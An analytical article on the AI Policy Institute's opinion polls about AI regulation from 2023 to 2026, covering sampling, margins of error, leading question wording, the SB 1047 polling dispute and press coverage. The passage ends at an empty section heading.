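# The AI Policy Institute's opinion polls as a tool of AI-safety advocacy, 2023 to 2026

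## The founding of the institute and its first national polls, 2023 to mid-2024

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that commissions opinion polls about artificial intelligence and uses the results to press for slower and more closely regulated development of the most advanced systems. Daniel Colson founded it in 2023. AIPI released its first poll that August, less than a year after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. Members of Congress were proposing AI bills at the time but had not passed a comprehensive law. Other pollsters were already asking Americans about AI, but unlike AIPI, most of them had no policy to promote.

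Americans may hold the views that AIPI reports even if its polls measure them unfairly, because a slanted question can still correctly show which way opinion leans. And even a fair measure of real opinion may have no effect on lawmakers.

### The plan

Colson came to AI policy from business. He had co-founded Reserve, which offered financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal-assistant company. He had also done research on military theory and catastrophic risk. AIPI gave this biography in its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, which names no donors and describes him as founder in one paragraph and co-founder in another.

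AIPI wrote openly that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill the gap. It described its mission as channeling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action." It planned to run frequent surveys, some of them on proposals already before Congress, and take the results to journalists and policymakers. AIPI expected the steady supply of data to "establish AIPI as a subject matter expert" among lawmakers, who would see that most voters wanted a slowdown and conclude that supporting caution would help them politically.

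The last step was the weak one, and AIPI partly conceded this in the same release by calling AI "less salient as a political issue than other topics," meaning that it mattered less to voters. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of the year's surveys by the research group AI Impacts, put the share of people who named AI as the most important political issue at under 1%. A voter who wants AI to slow down but votes on prices or immigration gives a politician little reason to act. In *New Poll: Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, AIPI tried to provide evidence that AI could affect votes. It showed voters unattributed quotations from politicians and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Calls for responsible regulation did best, and dismissive remarks by Senator Ted Cruz did worst. But the respondents were thinking about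 AI because a pollster had just raised it, so the poll could not measure how much AI would matter to voters compared with the economy in a real election.

AIPI's "core mission" was "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI, a conclusion it had settled on before it published any results. That does not make the results false. The polling company YouGov ran the first surveys, and AIPI published the toplines (the question wording with overall results) and crosstabs (the same results for each group of voters), so outsiders could check the questions. In *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list updated until January 2024, AI Impacts counted AIPI's work among the high-quality surveys but warned that AIPI was "a pro-caution advocacy organization," and both judgments seem right.

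### Panels, weights and margins

AIPI polls people through opt-in online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. Pew Research Center instead uses probability samples, picking people at random by drawing home addresses from a national list and writing to them. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods, accepted in its *Q&A* (2026) that opt-in polls can give similar results to random ones when measuring what all adults think about a topic. They are less reliable on young adults and on rare beliefs or behavior. They also attract "bogus respondents", who rush through the survey for the money and tend to answer "yes" or "approve." AIPI's headline findings mostly concern large majorities of all voters, where opt-in panels do best. The bogus respondents are a bigger problem, because AIPI often asks people whether they agree with a statement expressing worry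 about AI, and careless agreement is then counted as worry.

People who join panels differ from the electorate, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If college graduates make up half of a sample but only two-fifths of voters, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. AIPI's toplines for a survey of May 3, 2024, say it weighted by education, gender, race, "survey engagement" and the 2020 election results. Age is not on the list, although AI Impacts found that young people are more optimistic about AI. Weighting also can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. If people who enjoy online surveys are more at ease with computers than their neighbors, the poll will have that bias no matter how many people it samples.

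Weighting also reduces precision, which widens the margin of error. The margin is the range around a poll's result that would contain the true figure 19 times in 20 if chance in sampling were the only source of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is about 98/√*n* percentage points, or ±3.1 for 1,001 people. AIPI's first poll had 1,001 respondents and a stated margin of ±3.3. The small difference is consistent with an adjustment for weighting, which YouGov (2023) made in a similar survey that August. By the same formula, a margin of ±3.3 means the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 880 people. A poll of 1,000 with a stated margin of ±5.2 is about as precise as a random sample of 355.

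The same sum for AIPI's national polls gives the following, on the assumption that every stated margin allows for weighting:

| Dates of polling | Respondents | Stated margin | Random sample of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18–21, 2023 | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| September 2–6, 2023 | 1,118 | ±3.2 | about 940 |
| December 13, 2023 | 1,222 | ±4.2 | about 540 |
| May 3, 2024 | 1,053 | ±4.9 | about 400 |
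| June 1–5, 2024 | 1,481 | ±5.0 | about 380 |
| Late June 2024 | 1,040 | ±3.4 | about 830 |

AIPI named YouGov as its pollster for the first two surveys but named no firm in its releases of December 2023 and early June 2024. The survey with the largest sample is the least precise. A five-point margin of error does not undermine a fifty-point lead, but a badly worded question could, and the margin does not account for wording.

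A leading question pushes respondents toward an answer through its wording. In December 2023 AIPI reported that 73% agreed that the United States leads in technology "and that's why it should be a leader in setting the rules for AI." The question gave respondents a reason to agree but none to disagree. The labels on the answers can also have this effect. In May 2024 AIPI presented arguments for regulating present harms and for regulating future ones, then offered a choice between "weaker but known threats" and "more dangerous but unknown threats." Respondents preferred the second, 53% to 19%. AI Impacts reviewed surveys by many pollsters and found that misinformation, automation and surveillance were the risks most on people's minds, ahead of losing control of AI.

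Leaving out answer options can also affect a poll's results. A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated positions, usually with a "not sure" option. In the May 2024 survey, AIPI asked whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no middle option and no "not sure", and 83% chose slower. When the firm Public First offered a middle option in March 2023, 33% wanted to slow down, 11% to accelerate and 39% to continue at around the same pace. The samples were different and taken a year apart, so the missing middle option may not explain the whole 50-point gap, but it probably explains a good part of it.

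In a "push poll," strictly defined, a campaign contacts thousands of voters to spread damaging claims in the form of questions and has no interest in the answers. AIPI's surveys don't fit this definition, since AIPI uses samples of ordinary size and publishes the responses. People also use the term loosely for any poll with heavily loaded questions. Whether that description fits AIPI's surveys has to be judged question by question, and critics began to raise the issue seriously over its polling on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.

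### The poll of July 2023

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from July 18 to 21, 2023, and AIPI released the results in two batches in August, first on voters' worries about AI and then on their policy views. The most widely repeated result was that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up.

No single question in AI Impacts' record of the poll produced that pair of figures. In one question, which followed brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development." In another, 72% chose "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% chose "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence." AIPI seems to have combined the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. This apparent mix-up hardly changes the message, since caution led by at least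 60 points in both questions. The wording matters more, because "slowly and deliberately" sounds sensible even to someone content with the present pace. The option to actually slow down drew ten points less support. The AIMS survey, a separate project, asked in 2023 about the pace of development and let people call it fine. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% thought it too fast, 30% thought it fine and 2.5% thought it too slow.

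AIPI's launch release also gave two figures for the share of voters who believe that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, 83% in the headline and 86% in the text. The answers that AI Impacts lists support the higher figure: 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, while 7% thought it not at all likely. The 86% therefore includes the third of the sample who chose the mildest form of "likely", and just over half (53%) chose a stronger one. AIPI similarly announced that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten human existence. As AI Impacts records it, that question was about concern, and 33 of the 76 points came from people who were somewhat concerned.

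AIPI asked respondents whether they agreed that "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry," and 82% agreed while 13% disagreed. The question was leading, but its wording does not seem to have mattered much. A month earlier, the polling firm Ipsos had asked whether people trusted the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, and 83% did not. Ipsos also found that 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, which AIPI left out of its account of voters who wanted the federal government to intervene.

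In the second batch, which covered policies, voters supported licenses, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models by 64% to 13%. They wanted developers to demonstrate safety before release by 65% to 11%, and 76% wanted proof of origin attached to AI-generated images. A legally enforced pause on advanced research was less popular, at 49% to 25%. Respondents read brief arguments about most of these proposals before answering.

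Other pollsters' results from the same year give some idea of how far to trust the numbers:

- **A federal agency for AI.** AIPI found 56% in favor and 14% against, with the remaining 30% unsure. Monmouth University, polling by telephone in January, found 55% in favor and 41% against. Support was the same. The lopsided ratio that AIPI advertised came from the unsure.
- **Extinction as a global priority.** Three pollsters used the same sentence, which the Center for AI Safety had published that spring, on treating the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AIPI found 70% in agreement and 11% against. The research group Rethink Priorities found 59% and 26%, and YouGov, in a survey of its own, 55% and 18%.
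- **A pause.** AIPI's 49% was no higher than what others found. Rethink Priorities had 51% for a pause on AI research, and YouGov had 58% for a six-month pause on some kinds of development.

The extinction sentence is the most informative of these because the statement was identical, so its wording can't explain the extra 11 to 15 points. The difference may have come from polling voters instead of all adults, or from the questions that came before it.

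Pew Research Center (2023) provides one good check on AIPI's results because it used a random sample. It surveyed 11,201 adults between July 31 and August 6 and found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% more excited than concerned, with "equally" as a third choice. AIPI found 62% concerned, 21% excited and 16% neutral. Americans were plainly more worried than hopeful, and AIPI did not create that difference, but the size of the majorities depended a good deal on how pollsters asked the question.

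### From superintelligence to the race with China

In September 2023 AIPI asked about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which several companies had named as their goal. 80 Level's *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI* reported that 63% were for regulation that actively prevents it, 16% were against and 21% were unsure. Other AIPI results showed more support for the aim than for one means of achieving it. *Polls and surveys*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists 70% to 14% in favour of "preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities", but 49% to 20% in favour of an international treaty banning smarter-than-human AI.

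The September survey also covered more immediate matters. AIPI reported in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* that 73% wanted AI companies held liable for harms from their technology, while 11% did not. It also asked about "open-source" AI and found 47% against releasing powerful models this way and 23% in favor. In such a release, a company mainly publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. AIPI (2023) explained in a note that it had simplified the question because most respondents would not know the term. By May 2024 its wording was "models where the code is public", and opposition stood at 56% to 15%. The simplification is defensible, but it leaves some doubt about what respondents thought they were rejecting.

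In December 2023, the EU was completing its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and sets duties for the makers of large general-purpose models. AIPI described the law to 1,222 people and reported their answers in *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*. In the poll, 48% thought the EU should pass the law and 13% thought it should not. AIPI accurately called this a margin of nearly four to one, but that ratio leaves out the 39% who took neither side. In answer to a second question, 64% said the United States needed similar rules. That question mentioned testing requirements and "prioritizing safety over speed", a phrase that is hard to disagree with.

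In *New Poll: Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures*, AIPI announced the results of its early June 2024 poll. It reported that 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, while 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. AIPI wrote that it had forced voters to choose among four approaches, ranging from a complete pause to free development, but these two figures alone add up to 104%, so they cannot be shares of a single choice. Respondents may have rated or ranked the approaches instead. In that case, 80% found the certification plan acceptable, which is a weaker result than 80% preferring it to every other approach.

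Later that month AIPI turned to the argument that American companies made most often against regulation, that it would let China win. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach", by preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would be the first to have extremely powerful AI. The exact tie is partly luck, since a party making up a third of this sample would have a margin of error of nearly six points, but the agreement between the parties is real. However, the question presented caution as protection from terrorists without telling respondents that it might mean falling behind.

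Caution had a smaller lead when the questions posed a harder choice. In the same poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build as fast as possible and outpace China. A few weeks later, AIPI asked whether Donald Trump, in a second term, should prioritize staying ahead of China or keeping Americans safe from AI. Safety led by 15 points, with support from 48% of Trump voters and 48% of Biden voters. Caution led each time, but a senator who had seen only the 75% figure would have overestimated how firmly voters rejected the race.

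### Exclusives

AIPI usually gave a poll to one news outlet first. This gave the outlet an exclusive and AIPI a prominent first story for others to repeat. Some stories included more information about the source than others.

Axios reported AIPI's first poll in *Exclusive poll*, which called AIPI a "think tank" and said in the last paragraph that the institute "favors a cautious approach to AI deployment." The article gave percentages but not the poll questions. It also said that support for regulation does not necessarily mean trust in the regulators, citing a KPMG study that put confidence in the American government's ability to regulate AI at 49%. The Hill covered the same survey in *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* and described AIPI as a think tank "aimed at measuring public opinion", giving only half of AIPI's description of itself.

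Vox covered the July poll in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (2023) and was the first to report the superintelligence result in September. Sigal Samuel's September article was headlined "AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm 'no thank you.'" In the passages reproduced in Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don't Want "Super AI"* (2023), Samuel argued that social media had taught Americans to distrust technology executives, and that they now doubted whether the benefits of human-level AI justified the drawbacks. Her article was commentary that used the poll as support, which suited AIPI's plan better than a plain news report would have.

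TIME served its readers best. It identified AIPI as a nonprofit "that advocates for 'a more cautious path'" and quoted both answers to the China question, so they could judge the wording. It also repeated two of the older figures, 83% for the catastrophe question (the number from the mistaken headline) and 82% to 8% for slowing down.

The Trump poll went to Politico's technology newsletter. Robertson (2024), in *What voters want on AI from Trump*, called the sponsor the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute" and did not mention that it campaigned, so a reader would have taken it for a neutral research firm. Robertson included some of the answer options, among them a three-way choice in which 29% wanted rules as strict as possible, 38% wanted to remove barriers while adding safety regulation, 4% wanted no regulation, and 29% were not sure.

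Groups that repeated the numbers did not always name AIPI as the sponsor. PauseAI's list credits the 72% and the 83% to YouGov alone, although it credits other results to AIPI. The consumer group Public Citizen, which was still citing the 72% in 2026, names both YouGov and AIPI.

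## The dispute over question wording and California's SB 1047, 2024

Complaints that AIPI's questions were leading began with its first poll. In 2023, one online commenter trusted the overall result because the cautious answers were so consistently ahead, but felt that many of the longer questions were slanted toward caution. In a September 2024 release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI acknowledged "criticism of past public opinion research" on the California bill SB 1047 but did not name the critics. It responded with a new poll written jointly with an opponent of the bill.

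### Middle answers and extra arguments

The 2023 surveys allow a rough test of the complaint. In the AIMS survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, while 72% of AIPI's respondents wanted to slow it down. AIMS asked about the current pace, and people content with it could say it was fine (30% did) or that they were uncertain (19%). AIPI asked whether "we" should slow down or speed up, so people content with the pace had to choose one or give no view.

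If the two samples were alike, the difference in format added 23 points to the cautious side. The other side gained fewer points but started from only 2.5%, so AIPI found a larger majority for caution but a smaller ratio of cautious answers to opposing ones. When AIMS asked about a measure instead of the pace, its result was close to AIPI's, with 71% supporting government regulation that slows AI development. But when AIMS asked about opposition to such regulation, 37% were opposed, although 71% support leaves room for only 29%, so some respondents seem to agree with whatever a question proposes.

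Adding or removing arguments made less difference in an experiment by YouGov. On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some AI development, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported one. Support was 69% and opposition 13%. The question gave only one side's case, so the following week YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 adult citizens to one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% with a version that also quoted critics of the leaders' letter.

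YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, "at least for the wording tested." But the test was fairly weak. Each version went to about 333 people, so two results would have to differ by seven or eight points to be distinguishable from chance. All three groups had also just answered questions about AI ending humanity, which may have put them in a similar frame of mind. Support for a pause under the original wording fell eight points between the two polls. YouGov pointed out that the first poll came soon after the leaders' letter, but the questions before the pause question had also changed.

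### Seven polls on one bill

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to publish safety plans and take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would have let the state attorney general sue developers who broke the rules. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

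Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both commissioned polls. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported the results of one for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. Two of the bill's official sponsors, the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security Project Action, paid for others. Economic Security Project Action announced its results in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which also cited a Latino Community Foundation poll that put support among California's Latino voters at 75%.

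| Dates in 2024 | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety | California voters | 77% support |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| August 9–12 | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AIPI | Californians | 70% support |
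| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 80% want the governor to sign |
| September 13–14 | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Every group that commissioned a poll and had a side in the dispute over SB 1047 got the result it wanted. The bill's sponsors found the highest support. Their pollsters described AI systems that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, said that companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and gave no argument against the bill. AIPI's polls found lower support, and its July question included the opponents' case.

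AIPI's polls recorded rising support through the summer, but the increase from 59% to 65% could be chance, since the stated margins of the two polls combine to about seven points for the difference between them. Opposition also rose, because the share without an opinion fell from 22% to about 10%. Support for four provisions, on safety measures, cybersecurity, emergency shutdown and liability, rose by nine or ten points each. Such an even rise in under four weeks seems more likely to reflect a change in the sample or survey format than a change in voters' views of the bill.

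AIPI announced the July results in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. It wrote that support was "even higher" among Democrats, at 71%, and independents, at 51%, although the figure for independents was lower than the overall 59%. It left out the figure for Republicans, who supported the bill by 44% to 33%. The tech workers in the headline favored the bill by 64% to 17%, but AIPI did not say how many of them it had polled. If they were a tenth of the sample, their margin of error would be about 16 points.

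The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter, also promoted the poll in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The full results, which it published as *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), are less emphatic than either announcement. Support shrank as the questions came closer to a political decision: 59% supported the bill, 52% thought Newsom should sign it, and 47% wanted their representatives to vote for it. When asked about a representative who supported the bill, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that person, 16% said less likely, and 47% said it would make no difference. AIPI's release left out the answers about representatives, which would probably have been the most useful to a legislator.

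### Two descriptions of SB 1047

AIPI and the Chamber polled Californians about the same bill a month apart and found levels of support that differed by 31 points. Their questions shared little wording besides the bill's number.

| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires "safety tests" and creates liability | Creates "a new California state regulatory agency" |
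| Who must comply | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies" |
| When companies pay | If a model causes "catastrophic harm" and they lacked "appropriate precautions" | "if they don't implement orders from state bureaucrats" |
| Case for the bill | AI could aid cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons | None |
| Case against the bill | Less innovation, red tape, companies leaving, harm to small and open-source developers | Companies leaving and taking investment and jobs with them |
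| Closing words | "Do you support or oppose this legislation?" | "Given everything you just read, do you support or oppose" the proposal? |

"Small startup companies" is the most misleading phrase in the Chamber's question, because few small startups could spend $100 million on training a model. The mention of a new agency had more basis in fact. When the Chamber was polling, the bill still provided for a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Wiener removed the division by amendment on August 15. When AIPI described it in plain terms to Californians in July, 53% were in favor, 13% were against and 34% were unsure. The Chamber's respondents had also just read, in a question about whether California should lead the AI industry, that AI could bring the state $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Even so, opposition to the bill fell short of a majority.

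AIPI's wording had faults too, though smaller ones. Few people would oppose holding a company liable for a catastrophe that it failed to take proper precautions against. The supporters' case included specific, frightening dangers, while the opponents' case included an accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which is closer to an insult than an argument. But leaving out the $100 million threshold hurt the bill, because the question repeated the opponents' worry about small developers without the fact that answers it.

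The journalist Garrison Lovely collected reactions to the Chamber's poll for The American Prospect in August 2024. Wiener called its question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen." Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another sponsor of the bill, called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst." A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill thought the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. The strategist called AIPI's "a much fairer question" because AIPI had at least tried to balance the arguments. The Chamber replied that its wording came directly from the bill and highlighted the possible penalties.

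Wiener and Olle had an obvious interest in discrediting the poll, so the strategist's opinion counts for more, even though Lovely did not name the strategist. The comparison in the table also supports that opinion. The survey was still not a push poll in the strict sense, because the Chamber interviewed an ordinary sample and used the answers. However, according to The American Prospect, the Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter before it published the full poll, so the newsletter's readers could not check the wording at first.

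### Anthropic's amendments

In its poll of early August, AIPI went beyond general support and asked about changes to the bill proposed by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AIPI reported that voters rejected all of them:

- **Liability.** 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% wanted companies to be liable only after a catastrophe.
- **Whistleblowers.** 69% wanted broad protection that included contractors, and 17% wanted protection for direct employees only.
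- **The Frontier Model Division.** 56% wanted to keep it and 16% to remove it.
- **Redactions.** 51% opposed letting companies black out parts of their published safety plans, and 25% would have allowed it.

Colson called the results an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill in its existing form. That claim requires voters to have had views on fairly technical points of law, and probably few did. In a podcast after the veto, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (2024), Ball said Anthropic had worried that a company could face significant liability for a small procedural breach even if its model had harmed nobody, and that the whistleblower rules would have covered janitors and cafeteria staff. Going by AIPI's summary, its liability question offered a choice between preventing harm and paying for it afterward. Most people will choose prevention, so their answers are weak evidence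 of what they think about penalties for minor procedural breaches.

Specialists who had followed the bill closely for months also had trouble with its details, while an ordinary respondent had only a few sentences to go on. The podcast's host, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, asked whether the bill's shutdown requirement amounted to a ban on advanced open-source models. Ball, though he opposed the bill, told him that its drafters had removed that requirement for such models. The other guest, the law professor Kevin Frazier, then mentioned an exception for anyone who spent more than $10 million training such a model further.

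AIPI's later poll is a further reason for doubt. By late August Wiener had accepted several of the changes Anthropic wanted, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. AIPI still found 70% support for the bill, its highest figure, although some voters should have turned against the new text if they had been attached to the earlier one. Respondents could not have reacted to the amendments, because the poll's opening description of the bill was the same as in July and mentioned nothing that the amendments had changed. The earlier poll is decent evidence that Californians preferred precaution to compensation, but poor evidence that they opposed Anthropic's amendments.

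### The poll that Colson and Ball wrote together

Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who wrote the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, favored AI development and was skeptical of regulating it. He and Colson worked out the questions together, and AIPI polled 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, called the poll an "adversarial collaboration", meaning a study that opponents design together.

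The poll's opening question mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and then the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. AIPI reported that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%).

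Respondents next weighed a longer list of arguments, including a new one from opponents that lawmakers should deal with current harms first and leave long-term risks to the national government. On this question, 54% agreed more with supporters of the bill and 28% with opponents. Colson and Ball also named people and groups on each side. Supporters included most of the state legislature, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. Opponents included former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco mayor London Breed and many AI startups. Given these names and a further round of arguments, 48% sided with supporters, 33% sided with opponents and 19% were unsure.

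The bill's lead had shrunk from 37 points to 15, with most of the loss among Democrats. Democratic support fell from 68% to 61% and then to 50%, while Republican support went from 53% to 46% and then to 47%. Party loyalty is a likely reason, since Pelosi and Breed are prominent Democrats and Musk had more appeal on the right.

The three figures do not all measure the same opinion, because the later questions asked whom respondents agreed with instead of whether they supported the bill. A person can find the opponents' arguments better and still want the bill to pass. But the same change in question had not produced a comparable drop in AIPI's earlier polls. In July, 59% supported the bill and 57% agreed more with its supporters' arguments. In early August, the figures were 65% and 70%. The drop from 62% to 54% in September therefore probably came from the arguments themselves.

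The same comparison is the best measure of how far AIPI's own wording had tilted its results. In both July and early August, when AIPI wrote the opponents' case alone, 16% of respondents sided with it, compared with 28% when Ball helped write it. The critics were right that AIPI had presented the other side weakly. But support for the bill was 62% in the joint poll, between the 59% and 65% that AIPI had found on its own, so AIPI's wording had not created the majority.

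The joint poll's opening question put the supporters' case last, whereas the July question had put the opponents' case last, and AIPI did not report varying the order. The opponents' case in the joint poll's question was also an insider's argument about open-source software and market power. The Chamber's arguments about lost jobs and investment might have persuaded more people, so a fair question that included them could have produced a closer result. The published findings also did not show how much respondents cared about the bill. AIPI and Alexander both led with the 62% to 25% result, and Alexander did not mention the narrower ones.

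Whether respondents favored federal or state regulation depended on the alternatives they were offered. Rosenblatt asked whether AI policy was best handled at the federal or the state level, and 51% chose federal and 25% state. Colson and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive or leave regulation to the federal government, and 47% chose California and 34% the federal government. The two results are compatible, since voters can prefer a national law and still want the state to act when Congress does not. Lobbyists on either side could cite only the result that supported their position.

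AIPI's release included no comment from Ball on the results. The closest he came to commenting was in an essay after the veto, which Alexander quotes at length in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Ball feared that AI-safety advocates would now ally with unions and other critics of technology to seek much broader regulation. "Given public sentiment about AI", he wrote, this might be "the path of least resistance." He seems to have accepted that the public was wary of AI, but he saw this as a temptation advocates should resist and urged them to seek a compromise on narrower measures, such as audits and whistleblower protections.

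## New question designs and wider coverage, 2025 and 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. AIPI's polls on SB 1047 had found the most support for regulation among Democrats, so its best evidence came from voters whose party was out of power. Over the next two years, it chose names, places and topics more likely to interest Republicans, and it rewrote its self-description.

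### A Republican audience

After the 2024 election, AIPI began by polling voters on two approaches to AI, one it credited to Elon Musk, a prominent supporter of the new president, and the other to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Voters preferred Musk's by 62% to 11%, according to AIPI's *Media* page. But Musk's approach combined building AI infrastructure with managing catastrophic risks, while Andreessen's was "hands-off." Only Musk's option offered both growth and safety, so respondents who wanted both had to choose it, whatever they thought of either man.

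In January and February 2026, AIPI surveyed likely voters in places where that year's midterm elections were likely to be close, including 2,830 in ten House districts and 3,969 in eight states with Senate races. *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of each group preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. AIPI offered the same choice in a national poll in June and found a similar split of 78% to 8%. The battleground polls were useful because candidates in those races could not dismiss them as the opinion of people who lived elsewhere, but they did not measure whether anyone would change their vote over AI.

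AIPI also changed how its polling dealt with China. In 2024 it had treated competition with China as an argument against regulation that it needed to answer, but by 2026 it was presenting the threat from China as a reason to regulate. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills* (2026) reports a June 18 survey of 1,023 likely voters about three bills to control exports of AI chips and the equipment that makes them.

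| Bill | What it would do | Support / oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports | 66% / 13% | 72% | 63% |
| MATCH Act | Require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment | 63% / 14% | 77% | 59% |
| Chip Security Act | Make exporters add security checks and report diverted chips | 60% / 15% | 68% | 57% |

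Republicans supported every bill more than Democrats did, by 9 to 18 points. In the joint poll with Dean Ball on SB 1047, Democratic support had been 15 points higher than Republican support. Colson said that voters put security first when pollsters framed security and commercial innovation "as competing priorities", which is a fair description of the questions.

In its 2024 releases, AIPI wrote that Colson founded it "to advocate for" ethical oversight of AI. Early in 2026 it still described its work as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight." By June it described itself as an organization that "conducts independent research and polling." The new description omits AIPI's position on the subject of its polls, which readers need to know to judge them. AIPI also had a sister organization, the AI Policy Network, which worked to build support for a policy agenda. The network's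 president of government affairs supplied the comment for the battleground release.

### The AI Safety Majority

AIPI's most ambitious poll of the period was a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). AIPI wrote and ran the questionnaire itself and recruited respondents through opt-in panels. It had improved its methods since May 2024 by weighting for age and giving less weight to people who failed attention checks, which should reduce the effect of careless answers. The stated margin of error, ±4.2 points, is about the same as for a random sample of 540 people.

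AIPI cited a 2023 study in support of its panels, in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions word for word and got similar results. This is reasonable evidence that the panels were sound, but it does not show whether the questions were fair, because both surveys used the same wording.

In five forced choices, a form of oversight faced a lighter approach, and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results by party.

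| Oversight option | Alternative | All voters | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% to 8% | 77% to 9% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% | 62% to 23% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% to 20% | 64% to 24% |
| Required review before release | Voluntary review | 65% to 22% | 62% to 24% |
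| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% to 24% | 61% to 25% |

Under the "no regulation" option, the makers of AI would face no new rules and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Few Americans want this, so oversight beat it easily. In a Fox News poll of late 2025, about one in ten voters thought that nobody should regulate AI. By AIPI's own account, federal proposals divided over whether review should be voluntary or required, so no regulation was not the main alternative in Washington either. A large majority still preferred oversight to voluntary review, but the lead was 43 points instead of 70. AIPI put the 78% figure first, although the result against voluntary review is more useful to a legislator.

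AIPI wrote that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached," but the wording does not support this. The option for mandatory standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, and nothing in the question mentioned cost, delay or lost innovation. Other questions in the survey did give both sides, and those that asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal always put the opponents' argument last. In that format, 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, 65% supported a formal review process and 59% supported testing by government experts. Opposition ranged from 13% to 23%. These are probably AIPI's fairest measures of support for federal oversight.

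The Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, led its report on the survey with the 68% for formal review, writing that they "would support" the government creating such a process. But the question had asked whether they preferred it to a system in which companies tested their own models and the government stepped in mainly after something went wrong. The misreporting made little difference here, since 65% supported formal review when AIPI asked about it directly, but the same mistake could matter a great deal for other results in the survey.

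### One ban, two alternatives

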